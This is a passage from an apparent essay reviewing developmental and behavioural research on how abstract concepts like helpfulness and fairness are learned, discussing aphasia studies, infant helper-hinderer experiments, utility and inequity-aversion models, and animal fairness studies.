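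This is evidence against the view that abstract concepts can be learned only through language. It is weaker evidence against the view that language plays a larger role for abstract concepts than for concrete ones. Average scores were as low as 0.80, so the children had little room to do even worse on abstract words. Vigliocco and colleagues also matched the abstract and concrete words for the age at which children usually learn them, and left words usually learned at 10 or 11 out of the definition results because few children could define any. These choices made the comparison fair, but they may have excluded the abstract words that depend most on language.

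Another comparison suggests the opposite. Lorusso, Burigo and colleagues (2017), in *Learning and Using Abstract Words*, compared stories told by people with Down syndrome, who have particular difficulty with language, and people with Williams syndrome, who have more difficulty with visual and spatial tasks. Those with Down syndrome used a higher proportion of concrete words. But the two conditions differ in many ways, and people can have concepts they don't mention in a story.

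In *Assessing Abstract Thought and its Relation to Language*, Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues tested abstract thought with pictures instead of words. They tested 20 adults with aphasia, who had lost some of their language through brain damage, and 20 people without it. Participants saw a picture and chose which of four others went best with it. For example, one picture showed a fortune-teller with a crystal ball, and the choices were a firefighter, a doctor, a construction worker and a weather forecaster. The correct choice was the forecaster, because both predict things.

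The researchers counted a puzzle as abstract if, compared with the other choices, the two matching pictures neither looked alike nor usually appeared in the same place. People with aphasia were slower and less accurate overall than people without it, and they slowed down more as the puzzles became more abstract. This supports the idea that language helps with abstract thought. But abstract puzzles were also harder for people without aphasia, so the researchers used statistics to separate the effects of abstractness and difficulty.

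Other studies of aphasia are divided. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* describes people with aphasia who did worse on puzzles about relations than on puzzles that only required completing a visual pattern. But Kean et al. (2026) point to patients who can still do mathematics, reason about causes and work out what other people are thinking. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* examined two people with aphasia so severe that they couldn't name any pictures aloud. It concludes that people use the brain's language areas when they interpret pictured events, but can interpret them without those areas.

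### Why the results disagree

The studies of children and adults may not conflict, because they test different things. The children were still learning words. The adults had learned theirs decades before their strokes, so their results show whether people need language to keep using a concept. A man who learned what "predict" means through conversation might keep the concept after losing the word, but use it a little more slowly. A patient who can still work out what others are thinking may have needed language to develop that ability. Deaf people who grew up without a shared language are a better test of whether language is needed to develop it, and their understanding of false beliefs is especially relevant to honesty.

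The researchers also meant different things by "abstract". In the studies of children, it described words with low concreteness ratings, while in the picture puzzles it described how little the matching pictures had in common. That measure was almost unrelated to the concreteness of the word linking the pictures (a correlation of 0.08). In one of the more abstract puzzles, people had to match leather with milk, because both come from cows. In the puzzle about justice, which was among the most concrete, they had to match a set of scales with a judge's gavel rather than with one of three other hammers. Anyone who has seen a courtroom drama could do this without knowing what justice requires.

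Vigliocco, Ponari and Norbury (2018), in *Learning and Processing Abstract Words and Concepts*, review two ways children could learn abstract words, either from the other words they occur with in speech or from the emotions associated with them. They conclude that children may rely on these at different stages of development. If so, a child with poor language might learn "unfair" about as easily as "ladder", because being treated unfairly hurts, but later struggle with a word like "impartial".

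This seems to me the most likely reading of the evidence, though no study here tested it on values. It would mean that people don't need language to learn every abstract concept, and that language matters most where experience provides little information.

### What words can teach about appearances

People can learn much of a concept like "red" without perceiving it. A woman blind from birth can learn from conversation that blood and ripe strawberries are red, that pink is closer to red than to green, and that a red coat is easy to spot in snow. She can use these facts to draw conclusions that nobody has told her, though she can't pick out the red coat by looking.

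Text contains a lot of perceptual information. In Utsumi's tests, a text-only model predicted people's ratings of concrete words with an average correlation of 0.740. Adding photographs of the things the words name raised it only to 0.744, which was not a reliable improvement. The photographs did help when Utsumi limited how much information the model could take from text, so the two sources seem to have overlapped. But the ratings covered questions such as whether a thing has a characteristic colour, and a model can answer that correctly for lemons without being able to tell yellow from blue.

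Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues exclude new sensations from what definitions can teach. Nobody can learn what ochre looks like from a dictionary. Values are different, because a description can be enough to recognise an instance of one. A child who has learned what a bribe is from one sentence can recognise the first one she sees, provided she sees the money change hands and knows what the official is doing in return.

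## Helpfulness and what can be read from behaviour

People may be able to learn to recognise helpfulness without any verbal explanation. A viewer of the silent film can tell, without being told, that the woman who passes her neighbour the parcel is helping. But helpful acts don't look alike. You can help someone up a hill by pushing, by rolling a boulder off the path or by stepping aside, and a push up the hill looks much more like a push down it than like stepping aside. Helpful acts are alike in their effect on what another person is trying to do, so the viewer has to work out what that is.

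### Helping as raising someone's utility

In the simplest sense, an agent's utility is the value to that agent of reaching a goal minus the cost of reaching it. *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska et al., 2025) counts an act as helping if it aims to raise another agent's utility, either by reducing the cost or by increasing the reward. Someone who accidentally knocks a boulder out of a climber's path raises the climber's utility but isn't helping in this sense, because he wasn't trying to raise it.

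Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, had earlier put the idea into a formula:

*helper's utility = weight × other agent's utility − helper's own cost*

The weight measures how much an agent cares about the other agent compared with her own effort. It is positive for a helper, zero for someone indifferent, and negative for a hinderer, who does better when the other agent does worse.

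Suppose a climber gains 10 from reaching the top of a hill but loses 8 to the effort of climbing alone, so his utility is 2. A push from a passer-by would reduce his loss to 3 and raise his utility to 7, but she would lose 2 to the effort of pushing. If weight is how much she values his utility relative to her own, her utility is 2 × weight if she walks on and 7 × weight − 2 if she pushes. Pushing is better for her only if 5 × weight is more than 2, which means the weight must exceed 0.4.

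The summit's value doesn't affect this threshold as long as the man would climb without a push. If the summit were worth only 6 to him, he would stay at the bottom unless someone pushed him. A push would then raise his utility from 0 to 3, a gain of 3 instead of 5, so the passer-by would need a weight above two thirds.

An observer can use the same reasoning to infer the passer-by's weight from her behaviour. If she always does what she judges best, her push means that her weight is above 0.4. If she later refuses to give an equally useful push that would leave her 4 worse off, her weight must be below 0.8.

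Real people are less consistent than this, so Ullman and colleagues assume that agents usually, but not always, choose the better option. In a simplified version of their rule, the odds that the passer-by pushes are e^(5w − 2) to 1, where w is her weight. Someone with a weight of 1 would push about 95% of the time, compared with 12% for a weight of 0 and 0.1% for −1. If an observer starts out thinking that these three weights are equally likely, seeing one push should make the observer about 89% confident that the weight is 1. A second push under the same conditions would raise that to 98%.

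The observer doesn't need to know beforehand where the climber is going, because the full model compares every listed combination of goals and weights and favours those that best explain how both agents moved.

To test the model, Ullman and colleagues showed 20 adults videos of a small character and a large one in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small character wanted one of these objects. The large one might also want an object, or might want to help or hinder the small one, for instance by moving a boulder. The adults judged the large character's goal at four points in each of 24 scenes. The researchers compared the adults' answers with the model's, and with those of a rival model that used only ten visual cues, such as the distance between the two characters.

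The two models were equally good at telling whether the large character wanted an object or was dealing with the small character. The utility model's judgements of whether the large character was helping or hindering had a correlation of 0.73 with people's, compared with 0.44 for the cue model's. The cue model also did poorly on scenes with a boulder when the researchers had fitted it to scenes without one.

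So a viewer can tell help from hindrance in a silent video, but only by assuming that agents take efficient routes to their goals. That assumption doesn't have to come from language. But the adults had known the word "help" for decades and picked it from a list of answers, so their success doesn't show that anyone could acquire the concept by watching. Infants are a better test of that because they know little or no language.

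### Whether infants prefer helpers

In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants aged 6 and 10 months a character that tried and failed to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down. Offered a choice between these two, the infants preferred the helper. They were too young to have learned about helping from explanations, and many researchers took the result as a sign that moral evaluation begins before speech.

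Other laboratories have had trouble repeating this result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, but 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance.

A much larger attempt came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, describes tests of 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months at 37 laboratories on five continents. Usable results came from 567 infants. Of those who watched the hill scene, 49.34% chose the helper. Others watched characters push a lifeless object up or down the hill, to check whether infants simply like things that push upwards, and 55.85% chose the one that pushed up. Neither figure differed reliably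 from chance. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) then found a strong preference for the helper. Infants watched a puppet show in which a bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always rolled the ball back while another always ran off with it. Afterwards both rabbits appeared on the screen for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked "Who do you like?" The infants looked at the helper for an average of 10.1 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

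Woo and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Scenes with a dropped ball have tended to produce larger effects than scenes with a hill. Woo and colleagues also measured looking, which can vary by fractions of a second, whereas a reach is a single choice between two objects. Infants usually have to reach in front of an experimenter they have never met, and the ManyBabies tests took place shortly after the pandemic lockdowns, when many babies had seen few strangers. The infants in the 2026 study instead watched from home over a video call.

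Age probably isn't the whole explanation. The infants who looked longer at the helper were a little older than those in the ManyBabies project, but the ones who reached at random in 2020 were older still. With only 24 infants, the result could be due to chance, though 22 out of 24 would be very unlikely. The new study changed the scene, the measure and the setting together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Testing the same infants with both scenes and both measures would help.

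Here the researchers take a longer look as a sign of liking, not of surprise. But an infant might also look longer at the rabbit whose scenes ended with the bear catching a ball simply because that ending is more interesting.

The preference, whatever its nature, is easily disturbed. In two further experiments, Woo and colleagues had one of the rabbits act out of character in one of five scenes. When the exception came last, 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and one of the three analyses found a preference. When it came first, 35 of 69 did, and no analysis found a preference. A viewer who tracked how much each rabbit cared about the bear should have been able to allow for a single exception. On balance, the evidence supports some preference for helpers in some scenes before the first birthday, but not the robust early moral sense that seemed likely after the 2007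 result.

Even a robust preference between helpers and hinderers would combine two abilities, telling help from hindrance and caring about the difference, and neither guarantees the other. In *Bonobos Prefer Individuals that Hinder Others over Those that Help* (2018), Krupenye and Hare found that bonobos reliably chose hinderers. The bonobos must have noticed some difference between the two characters, or they would have chosen at random. They also preferred a dominant character to a subordinate one, and Krupenye and Hare suggest that hinderers attracted them by seeming dominant. The bonobos may therefore have seen a winner and a loser, without thinking of anyone as helping. But a creature could in principle recognise help and still prefer the hinderer, as people do when they dislike the victim.

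### What infants expect a helper to do next

Testing what infants expect, regardless of which character they like, is a more direct way to find out what they understand. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (Pepe, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind, each with 52 infants aged 14 or 15 months.

In the first three experiments, infants watched animated characters on a hill. One struggled to push a boulder up. In some scenes a second character helped it, and in others a third pushed it back down. In a new scene, a wall stood between a character and the place it wanted to reach. In Experiment 1, either the helper or the hinderer from the hill moved the wall out of the way for the character that had struggled with the boulder. Experiment 2 was the same except that a newcomer needed the help. In Experiment 3, the helper from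 the hill chose between its earlier partner and a newcomer.

| Experiment | Event that might surprise infants | Seconds of looking | Comparison event | Seconds of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hinderer helps the original partner | 20.9 | Helper helps the original partner | 17.2 |
| 2 | Hinderer helps a newcomer | 19.4 | Helper helps a newcomer | 19.6 |
| 3 | Helper chooses a newcomer | 18.0 | Helper chooses the original partner | 18.3 |
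| 4 | Helper chooses A | 8.7 | Helper chooses C | 7.4 |

The infants seemed surprised when the hinderer helped the character it had previously hindered (a moderate effect size of 0.45), but not when the recipient was a newcomer. Pushing a boulder and moving a wall involve quite different movements, so the infants can't have been expecting to see a familiar motion again. They apparently connected the two acts by how each affected the recipient.

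In Experiment 3, infants showed no expectation either way. Pepe and colleagues thought that infants might accept both choices because they did not know how much the helper cared about the newcomer. Experiment 4 therefore gave them information about how much a helper cared about each of three characters, A, B and C, who each tried to get a ball that was out of reach. When A was alone, the helper helped A. When A and B both needed help, it chose B, and when B and C did, it chose C. Infants saw each event three times, so the helper assisted all three characters equally often. They then saw A and C together for the first time, and looked longer when the helper chose A (an effect size of 0.37).

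Pepe and colleagues conclude that the infants placed A, B and C on a single scale of how much the helper cared about them. If C matters more to the helper than B, and B more than A, then C should come before A. The helper's general kindness couldn't explain the infants' expectation, because the same helper made every choice.

However, the infants may not have needed to rank the characters on a scale to expect the helper to choose C over A. The helper had passed over A on three of the six occasions when A needed help, but had never passed over C. An infant who remembered only who tended to get help, without comparing A and C through B, would also expect C to get it. A chain of five characters, each preferred to the one before, would be a better test, because the second and fourth characters would have the same record of being chosen and passed over. Only an infant who ranked the characters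 on a scale would expect the helper to favour the fourth.

Infants in Experiment 4 formed expectations easily even though the characters who needed help kept changing, so the infants in Experiment 2 probably weren't just confused by a newcomer's arrival. But Experiment 2 changed both the recipient and the goal, and changing both at once might still have been too much for them.

An infant can expect someone to help a particular partner without having the concept of a helpful person. In the utility model, the infants inferred a weight for one pair of characters, but calling someone helpful is a claim about the weight she gives people in general, including strangers. A gangster may do anything for his brother but help no one else. An infant who had learned only about relationships could predict how he would treat his brother, but would have no reason to distinguish him from a woman who helps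 whoever is nearby.

The infants may have been reasonable not to extend their expectations of the helper to new recipients. In Experiments 1 and 2 they had seen it help only one character, which is weak evidence of general kindness. Pepe and colleagues suggest showing infants a character that helps many others without favouring any of them. Other studies have found that infants do extend their expectations to new recipients. For instance, they no longer expect a hinderer to share equally.

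### Lowering a cost or making success possible

It is also unclear whether infants understand help in the way the utility model describes it. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues tested this with 12-month-olds, 24 in each experiment. A character took a long route around a barrier to reach a strawberry when the character was alone, and a short route when a helper cleared a gap.

The infants then saw the helper clear one of two obstacles, either of which took the same effort to clear. In one experiment, both obstacles blocked a path to the strawberry, but one path was shorter. In the other, one of the obstacles wasn't in the other character's path. If infants think that a helper is trying to raise the other character's utility, they should have looked longer when it cleared the obstacle whose removal was less useful. They didn't reliably look longer in either experiment. They looked for 15.9 seconds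 when the removal was useless and 16.4 seconds when it was useful.

The infants did understand the character that wanted the strawberry. When the gap was clear, they looked for 17.3 seconds if the character took a pointless detour and 10.0 seconds if it went straight to the strawberry. They seem to have expected an agent to save its own effort, but not a helper to save someone else's.

One way to reconcile this with the results from 14- and 15-month-olds is that infants start with a simpler idea of helping, which Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues call "enabling": making success possible for someone who would otherwise fail. The wall and the out-of-reach ball in the experiments by Pepe and colleagues fit this idea well. In the strawberry experiments, clearing either path to the strawberry would count as help, but clearing an obstacle would not if the character could get there anyway. An infant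 with this idea would have no reason to be surprised in either experiment. The infants in the two studies also differed in age by two or three months, which can matter a great deal at that stage.

Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues then tested 64 three-year-olds, who could answer questions. The children watched a scene in which a rock blocked a character's shortest route to an apple. One bystander cleared that route, while another moved a rock that made no difference. When asked which bystander had helped, 61% of the children answered correctly. When the second bystander instead moved a rock into the character's way, 64% did. Both results are modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The character could have reached the apple without help in both cases, so the results suggest that by this age children count saving someone effort as helping.

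They were worse at choosing how to help. When they could clear either a short route or a long one themselves, they picked the more useful option about half the time. Perhaps they thought either route would help, since both got the character to an apple.

These results leave open how much language contributes. The three-year-olds had heard people use the word "help" for about two years, and the researchers used it in their questions. Some of what the children had heard may have misled them. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues point out that adults sometimes praise a child for helping when the child has made more work for them. A toddler who floods the floor while washing up may hear the same "thank you for helping" as one who dries a plate. The child could learn from this that intending to help matters, or only that being near the task does. In the experiment, 33 of the 64 children at first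 said that both bystanders had helped, including the one who moved the irrelevant rock.

Adults don't always follow the utility model either. In one of the maze scenes, the small character was almost at the flower when the large one came up, pushed it one step and left. People saw this as help, but the model didn't classify it that way because the small character hardly needed the push and the large one could have avoided the effort. Ullman and colleagues also note that people help with goals they think are very unlikely to be achieved. Someone who spends the night searching for a neighbour's dog is helping even if she suspects that the dog is dead.

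### When the visible goal is a poor guide

The harder cases for the definition are those in which someone gets what he seems to want and is no better off.

A stranger gives a woman a boost near the top of a climbing wall. He helped her if she just wanted to reach the top, but he defeated her goal if she wanted to get there by herself. The definition can handle this case, because a boost that defeats her goal lowers her utility. But her climbing would have looked much the same with either goal. Her reaction might show which one she had, since a viewer who sees her climb down, glare at the stranger and start again can work out that she wanted to do it alone. Silent footage can therefore be enough to correct a mistake about unwanted help, but often only after the help has been given.

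Even a person's reaction can mislead a viewer when the apparent help is flattery. Suppose a man sings for a friend before an audition, and he beams when she tells him he is wonderful. If he wanted to feel admired, she has helped him, but if he wanted to know whether he was ready, she has made things worse while appearing to help. More footage might show him failing the audition, but he could fail after honest praise too. A viewer would need to know what the friend said and whether she believed it to distinguish flattery from honest praise.

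Some goals are harmful to the person who has them. Like the hinderer with the ball, a parent who moves a hot kettle away from a toddler's hand takes away something that another agent is trying to get. But an observer who has been scalded, or has seen a child scalded, can include the pain in the toddler's utility, and the parent then counts as a helper. The observer can do this without words, but must look beyond the goal that the toddler's reaching reveals.

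Longer footage is less useful when a person's own goals conflict. On Monday a man who is trying to stop drinking pours away all the alcohol in the house. On Friday he stretches for a bottle on a high shelf, and his sister hands it to him. Like the woman with the parcel, she has made someone's goal easier to reach. The film records both of his actions, and a model that inferred his wants from his movements could assign a value to each want. But it would still need a reason to help with Monday's wish rather than Friday's. He might have given that reason himself by asking his sister on Monday to refuse him if he ever reached for a bottle again.

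## Fairness and what equal shares leave out

Knowing what someone wants is often enough to help them. Fairness usually matters when two people want the same thing, and then knowing what each wants doesn't settle who should get it.

Imagine a photograph of two brothers at a kitchen table. Leo has three sweets in front of him and Max has one. If fairness means equal shares, the split is unfair, and anyone who can count can see that from the photograph.

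But people also use other principles, which can make the same split fair. One is desert, the idea that people's shares should match what they contributed. If the sweets are payment for shelling peas, and Leo shelled three bowls while Max shelled one, each boy has what he earned. Another is need. If Leo is diabetic and his blood sugar is dangerously low, he should have the extra sweets even if he shelled nothing. People also care about procedure, or how the division was made. If the brothers took one sweet each and agreed to toss a coin for the other two, and Leo won, the result is fair although he neither earned nor needed more. It would then be unfair for Max to grab a sweet back, even though that would make the shares equal.

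A film of the whole afternoon would show the peas, the coin toss and perhaps Leo's trembling hands, but not what the boys had agreed the coin would decide. If Leo did most of the work and Max had missed lunch, desert would favour Leo and need would favour Max, and no film could show which principle should take priority.

### A formula for disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), gave the principle of equality a mathematical form. In their model, some people care about what they get and also dislike getting less or more than others. For two people, the formula is:

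*Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ × max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ × max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)*

Here Uᵢ is one person's utility, xᵢ is what that person gets, and xⱼ is what the other person gets. α measures how much someone minds having less than the other person, and β how much they mind having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1, and that it is no larger than α because people usually mind being behind more than being ahead.

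Max has two fewer sweets than Leo, so his utility is 1 − 2α. Leo's is 3 − 2β. An equal split would give each boy a utility of 2.

Fehr and Schmidt suggested values from 0 to 4 for α and from 0 to 0.6 for β to match how people behave in experiments. If Max's α is 1, his utility is −1, so he would prefer that neither boy got any sweets, which would give him 0. If Leo's β is 0.6, his utility is 1.8, so he would prefer to give Max a sweet, which would raise it to 2. If Leo's β is 0.25, his utility is 2.5, so he would keep all three.

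Adults do behave rather like Max. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Players often reject low offers, even though this costs them money.

However, the formula doesn't include how much work each boy did on the peas. Max's utility is the same whether he did a quarter of the work or all of it. Fehr and Schmidt used equal shares as the standard because participants in these experiments arrive as equals and get their roles at random. One could replace equal shares with deserved shares, but somebody would first have to decide what each boy deserved, which is the difficult part.

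The formula also leaves out what else Leo could have done. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, found that players rejected the same offer at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. Keeping three and giving one seems meaner if Leo could have chosen two each than if his only alternative was to keep all four. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter and that their model doesn't explicitly represent them. They cite an experiment in which players demanded more when a person chose the offer than when a random device did.

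Suppose the boys' mother is watching and has no sweets. With three people, the model averages each person's comparisons with the other two. She loses α × (3 + 1) ÷ 2 if the boys have three and one, and α × (2 + 2) ÷ 2 if they have two each. Both come to 2α, so in the model she has no reason to prefer the equal split, although many parents would see the unfairness at once and do something about it. Fehr and Schmidt call this inequity aversion "self-centered", because each person in the model compares other people's shares only with their own.

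The formula also describes how strongly someone values equality, not whether he can recognise an unfair split. A boy whose α and β are both 0 could know that a split was unfair and not mind.

### What infants expect when someone shares things out

In most fairness experiments with infants, the infants watch others receive things and get nothing themselves. Buyukozer Dawkins, Sloane and Baillargeon (2019), in *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, showed 9-month-olds two identical penguin puppets that danced and cried "Yay, yay!" when a woman announced that she had cookies. She then gave each penguin one cookie or gave both cookies to one penguin. The researchers also ran several variations. Each infant saw only one outcome, and each figure in the table is based on ten infants.

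| What the infants saw | Seconds looking at unequal shares | Seconds looking at equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Woman gives two cookies to lively penguins | 23.0 | 14.1 |
| Woman gives two cookies to motionless penguins | 14.3 | 16.4 |
| Woman lifts covers from empty mats, then gives out two cookies | 22.6 | 14.6 |
| Woman lifts covers to reveal two cookies already there | 14.1 | 16.8 |
| Woman puts two cookies on mats and slides a mat to each penguin | 22.8 | 15.4 |
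| Woman does the same with four cookies (3:1 or 2:2) | 17.8 | 20.6 |

Infants didn't look longer at unequal shares when the penguins were motionless, as they should have if they simply found lopsided displays more interesting. Unequal shares also drew no extra attention when the woman only uncovered them, so infants didn't seem to expect similar creatures to have similar amounts. With the sliding mats, the woman approached both penguins equally often, which addressed the possibility that infants were reacting to her ignoring one of them. Infants seem to have been surprised by somebody dividing things unequally between two living recipients.

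In a further experiment, 4-month-olds also expected two cookies to be shared equally. But the 9-month-olds missed the inequality in a three-to-one split, the same division as in the photograph of Leo and Max. Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues think that infants have a general expectation of fairness from very early on but can apply it only in simple cases. The results also fit a narrower expectation, that nobody should get nothing while someone else gets something.

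Older infants do notice less extreme splits. *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* reports that infants aged 12 to 15 months looked longer at three-to-one divisions than at equal ones. Gill and Sommerville (2023), in *Generalizing across moral sub-domains*, used a split of five cookies to one, so that each recipient got something. When the person handing out the cookies had earlier helped somebody, infants aged 14 to 27 months looked at this split for 22.5 seconds and at an equal one for 13.5. If she had hindered somebody, they looked at both for about the same time.

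This link between fairness and helping makes it harder to say which value the infants were recognising. They might have sorted people into nice and nasty, and expected the nice ones to behave well in general. They would still have to see an equal division as the nicer act, but they would not need to understand fairness as separate from kindness.

### Rewards for work

Sloane, Baillargeon and Premack (2012), in *Do Infants Have a Sense of Fairness?*, tested whether infants always expect equal shares. A woman promised two others stickers if they put away some toys, then left. She came back, looked into their transparent boxes to see who had put toys away, and gave both a sticker. Infants aged about 21 months looked longer when only one of the two had worked (58.4 seconds) than when both had (30.2 seconds).

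Sloane and colleagues repeated the experiment with boxes that the woman giving the stickers couldn't see into, to check whether the infants had just been puzzled by the idle woman or had liked seeing all the toys in one box. The infants now looked for 33.9 seconds when one person had worked and 38.8 when both had, not a reliable difference. They seem to have objected to equal rewards only when the woman giving the stickers could tell who had worked.

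The experiment is good evidence that infants don't simply approve of equal shares, but weaker evidence that they understand desert. An infant who expected only that someone who did no work would get no sticker would react the same way, without any idea that three bowls of peas should earn three times as much as one. A test for proportion would need both people to work, but to do different amounts.

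The scenes also contained a lot of speech. In another version, the woman didn't promise stickers beforehand but still told the others aloud to tidy up, and the results were similar. Sloane and colleagues chose slightly older infants for these scenes partly because the language was more complex. So the results don't show that infants would have formed the same expectation from a silent film.

### Four features of justice

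Surian, Parise and Geraci (2025), in *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants*, argue that infants may have a rudimentary concept of justice. They start from a definition of justice in sixth-century Roman law, the constant will to give each person what they are due, and draw four features from it.

One feature of fairness is impartiality, or applying a rule to everyone without favouritism. The experiments with cookies and stickers provide evidence of it, as does the only study of procedural fairness in toddlers that Surian and colleagues found. In that study, two puppets asked for help opening a box. One helper made both wait equally long, while another helped one puppet at once and made the other ask several times. Both puppets always got help in the end, but toddlers looked longer at the unequal treatment. Researchers have yet to test whether infants care about procedure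 when someone divides resources, or whether they expect a needier recipient to get more.

Fairness also involves agency. A flood that destroys one farm and spares the next is bad but not unfair, because nobody chose who would suffer. Infants' indifference to how things are shared between motionless puppets fits this idea. Infants also seem to consider what the person dividing things was trying to do. In one experiment with 10-month-olds, a character gave a strawberry to one recipient, then tried but failed to give a second, either to the same recipient or to the other. The shares were the same in both cases, but infants looked longer when a third character approached the one that had tried to give both strawberries to the same recipient. The formula can't represent this difference, because it uses only what each person ends up with.

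Justice also involves obligation, in that people can demand what they are due rather than beg for it. Infants as young as 9 months looked longer when someone rewarded a character that had divided things unfairly or hit one that had divided them fairly. Surian and colleagues consider this only weak evidence of a sense of obligation, because people also punish those they dislike or want to control.

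The last feature is conflicting claims. People usually argue about justice when each has some claim to the same thing. By about 10 to 13 months, infants can recognise that two characters are in conflict, but nobody has shown that this affects what they think is fair. Surian and colleagues suggest that conflicting claims may be the usual setting for justice rather than an essential part of the concept.

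This gap limits how much the infant studies can show. The two penguins were identical, and neither had done anything to earn a cookie or seemed hungrier than the other. Equal shares are the obvious answer when nothing distinguishes the recipients. Leo and Max are a hard case because each may have a reason to get more.

Older children can recognise an unequal split without thinking it very serious. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) asked 62 American four-year-olds to rate various acts. The children thought that taking more chalk than another child was less bad than hitting someone, and about as bad as wearing pyjamas to school. They gave these ratings even when told that both children had helped equally to carry the chalk outside. Yucel and colleagues suggest that children can see the harm in a punch immediately, whereas the harm in an unfair share is often indirect. In earlier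 research, children judged unfairness more harshly when researchers drew attention to the harm it caused.

### Learning what is normal by watching

Almost all the infants in these studies grew up in Western countries. *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution* (Meristo and Zeidler, 2022) compared 16 infants from Sweden with 21 Samburu and 17 Kikuyu infants from Kenya, all aged 12 to 20 months. The infants watched an animated circle either give two triangles one strawberry each or give both strawberries to one triangle.

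Swedish infants looked longer at the unequal shares. Samburu infants looked longer at the equal ones, as if they had expected one triangle to get both strawberries. Kikuyu infants looked at both for about the same time.

Meristo and Zeidler had predicted this pattern from what infants in each group were likely to see at home. The Samburu are mostly herders, and their status depends heavily on age and sex, while Swedish society puts more emphasis on equal shares. The Kikuyu fall in between. These infants were too young to follow much explanation of who should get what, so if their expectations really differed, they probably learned them by watching.

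An infant could also see unequal shares in a community that cares about balance over time. Meristo and Zeidler point out that people who share with the same neighbours for years can even things out slowly, whereas strangers who may never meet again have to do so at once. If Max had three sweets yesterday, the photograph of today's shares shows only half of an equal arrangement. A toddler who can't keep track of yesterday's sweets would see only that somebody gets more. But older Samburu and Kikuyu children don't think of equal division as a general norm in their communities, so infants' short memories don't fully explain the difference.

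The samples are too small to support firm conclusions, though. Each infant saw only one of the two outcomes, so the Swedish result compares groups of about eight. Infants also sometimes look longer at what they expect when a task is difficult, and the Kenyan infants may have found this one difficult because they had less experience of watching screens. That explanation is less likely, but still possible, given that infants in all three groups paid similar attention to the animation as a whole.

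Even a larger study at this age might not show how the expectations began. The 4-month-olds who expected equal shares were American, and nobody has tested Samburu infants that young. All infants might start out expecting equal shares, and some might later learn otherwise. Or 4-month-olds might already have learned from how people around them behave.

A study within Sweden also suggests that experience matters. In *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers*, Meristo, Szepanski and Strid (2025) showed 54 toddlers aged about 18 months a mouse sharing four bananas between two monkeys. When three-to-one and equal outcomes appeared side by side, 35 of the toddlers looked longer at the unequal one. This looking preference was stronger among toddlers who went to preschool. Having siblings made no reliable difference, and neither did how often parents mentioned thoughts, wishes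 and feelings while discussing pictures with their child.

This is weak evidence for watching over talking, because only 12 of the toddlers went to preschool, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Preschool teachers also talk a lot about sharing. The researchers counted words like "sad" and "want", so a parent who often said "one each" would have scored nothing for it.

### Cucumbers and grapes

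If humans evolved a sense of fairness, other animals that cooperate might have some of it too. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal tested this with five female capuchin monkeys, which exchanged tokens for food. When one monkey got cucumber and its partner got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the first monkey often refused to continue. Some threw the cucumber at the experimenter.

The monkey seems to be protesting unfairness, but it might instead have been disappointed to get cucumber after seeing a grape, whatever its partner received. It would then resemble the spoiled child who expected all the car-washing money. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers can hold up a grape without giving it to anyone, or put it in an empty cage.

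In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024), Ritov, Völter and colleagues combined the original data from 23 studies of this kind, covering 302 animals from 18 species. The animals were not reliably more likely to refuse food when a partner got a better deal. They were more likely to refuse it when better food was in view, and whether a partner received that food made almost no difference.

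This seriously weakens the case that Brosnan and de Waal's monkeys were objecting to unfairness, but it doesn't prove that no animal does. The analysis left out other kinds of test, and Ritov and colleagues couldn't get the data for several eligible studies. Among the 43 capuchins, neither explanation had reliable support.

People respond differently in similar experiments: they react to a partner's better treatment in a way that disappointment alone doesn't explain. Ritov and colleagues also report that in every culture studied so far, children as young as four will give something up to reject a division that leaves them with less than someone else. This reaction seems to vary less across cultures than infants' expectations about how others should share. But α measures how much an individual minds getting a smaller share, and a monkey or a child could mind that without being able to recognise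 an unfair division between two others.

### One word for several principles

English speakers use "fair" for equal shares, earned shares, shares that match people's needs and proper procedures. Words in other languages don't always have the same range of meanings. Surian and colleagues describe an Italian girl who shouted "Non è giusto!" because her kindergarten teacher had favourites. They translate this as "It is not fair!", but *giusto* can also mean "right" or "correct", as in the correct answer to a sum.

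People can have a concept without having a separate word for it. So even if some languages have no exact equivalent of "fair", that doesn't show that English speakers get the concept from their language and not from experience. The girl's word was broader than "fair", but she applied it to a clear case of unfairness. When her father asked why the teacher shouldn't have favourites, she answered that the other children would feel bad.

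The argument from translation is more convincing as a claim about which principles people group together. An infant could expect equal shares of cookies, and no sticker for someone who didn't tidy up, without thinking of these as examples of the same thing. Hearing "fair" used for both could lead a child to connect them, as with the cake, the race and the cousins' pay.

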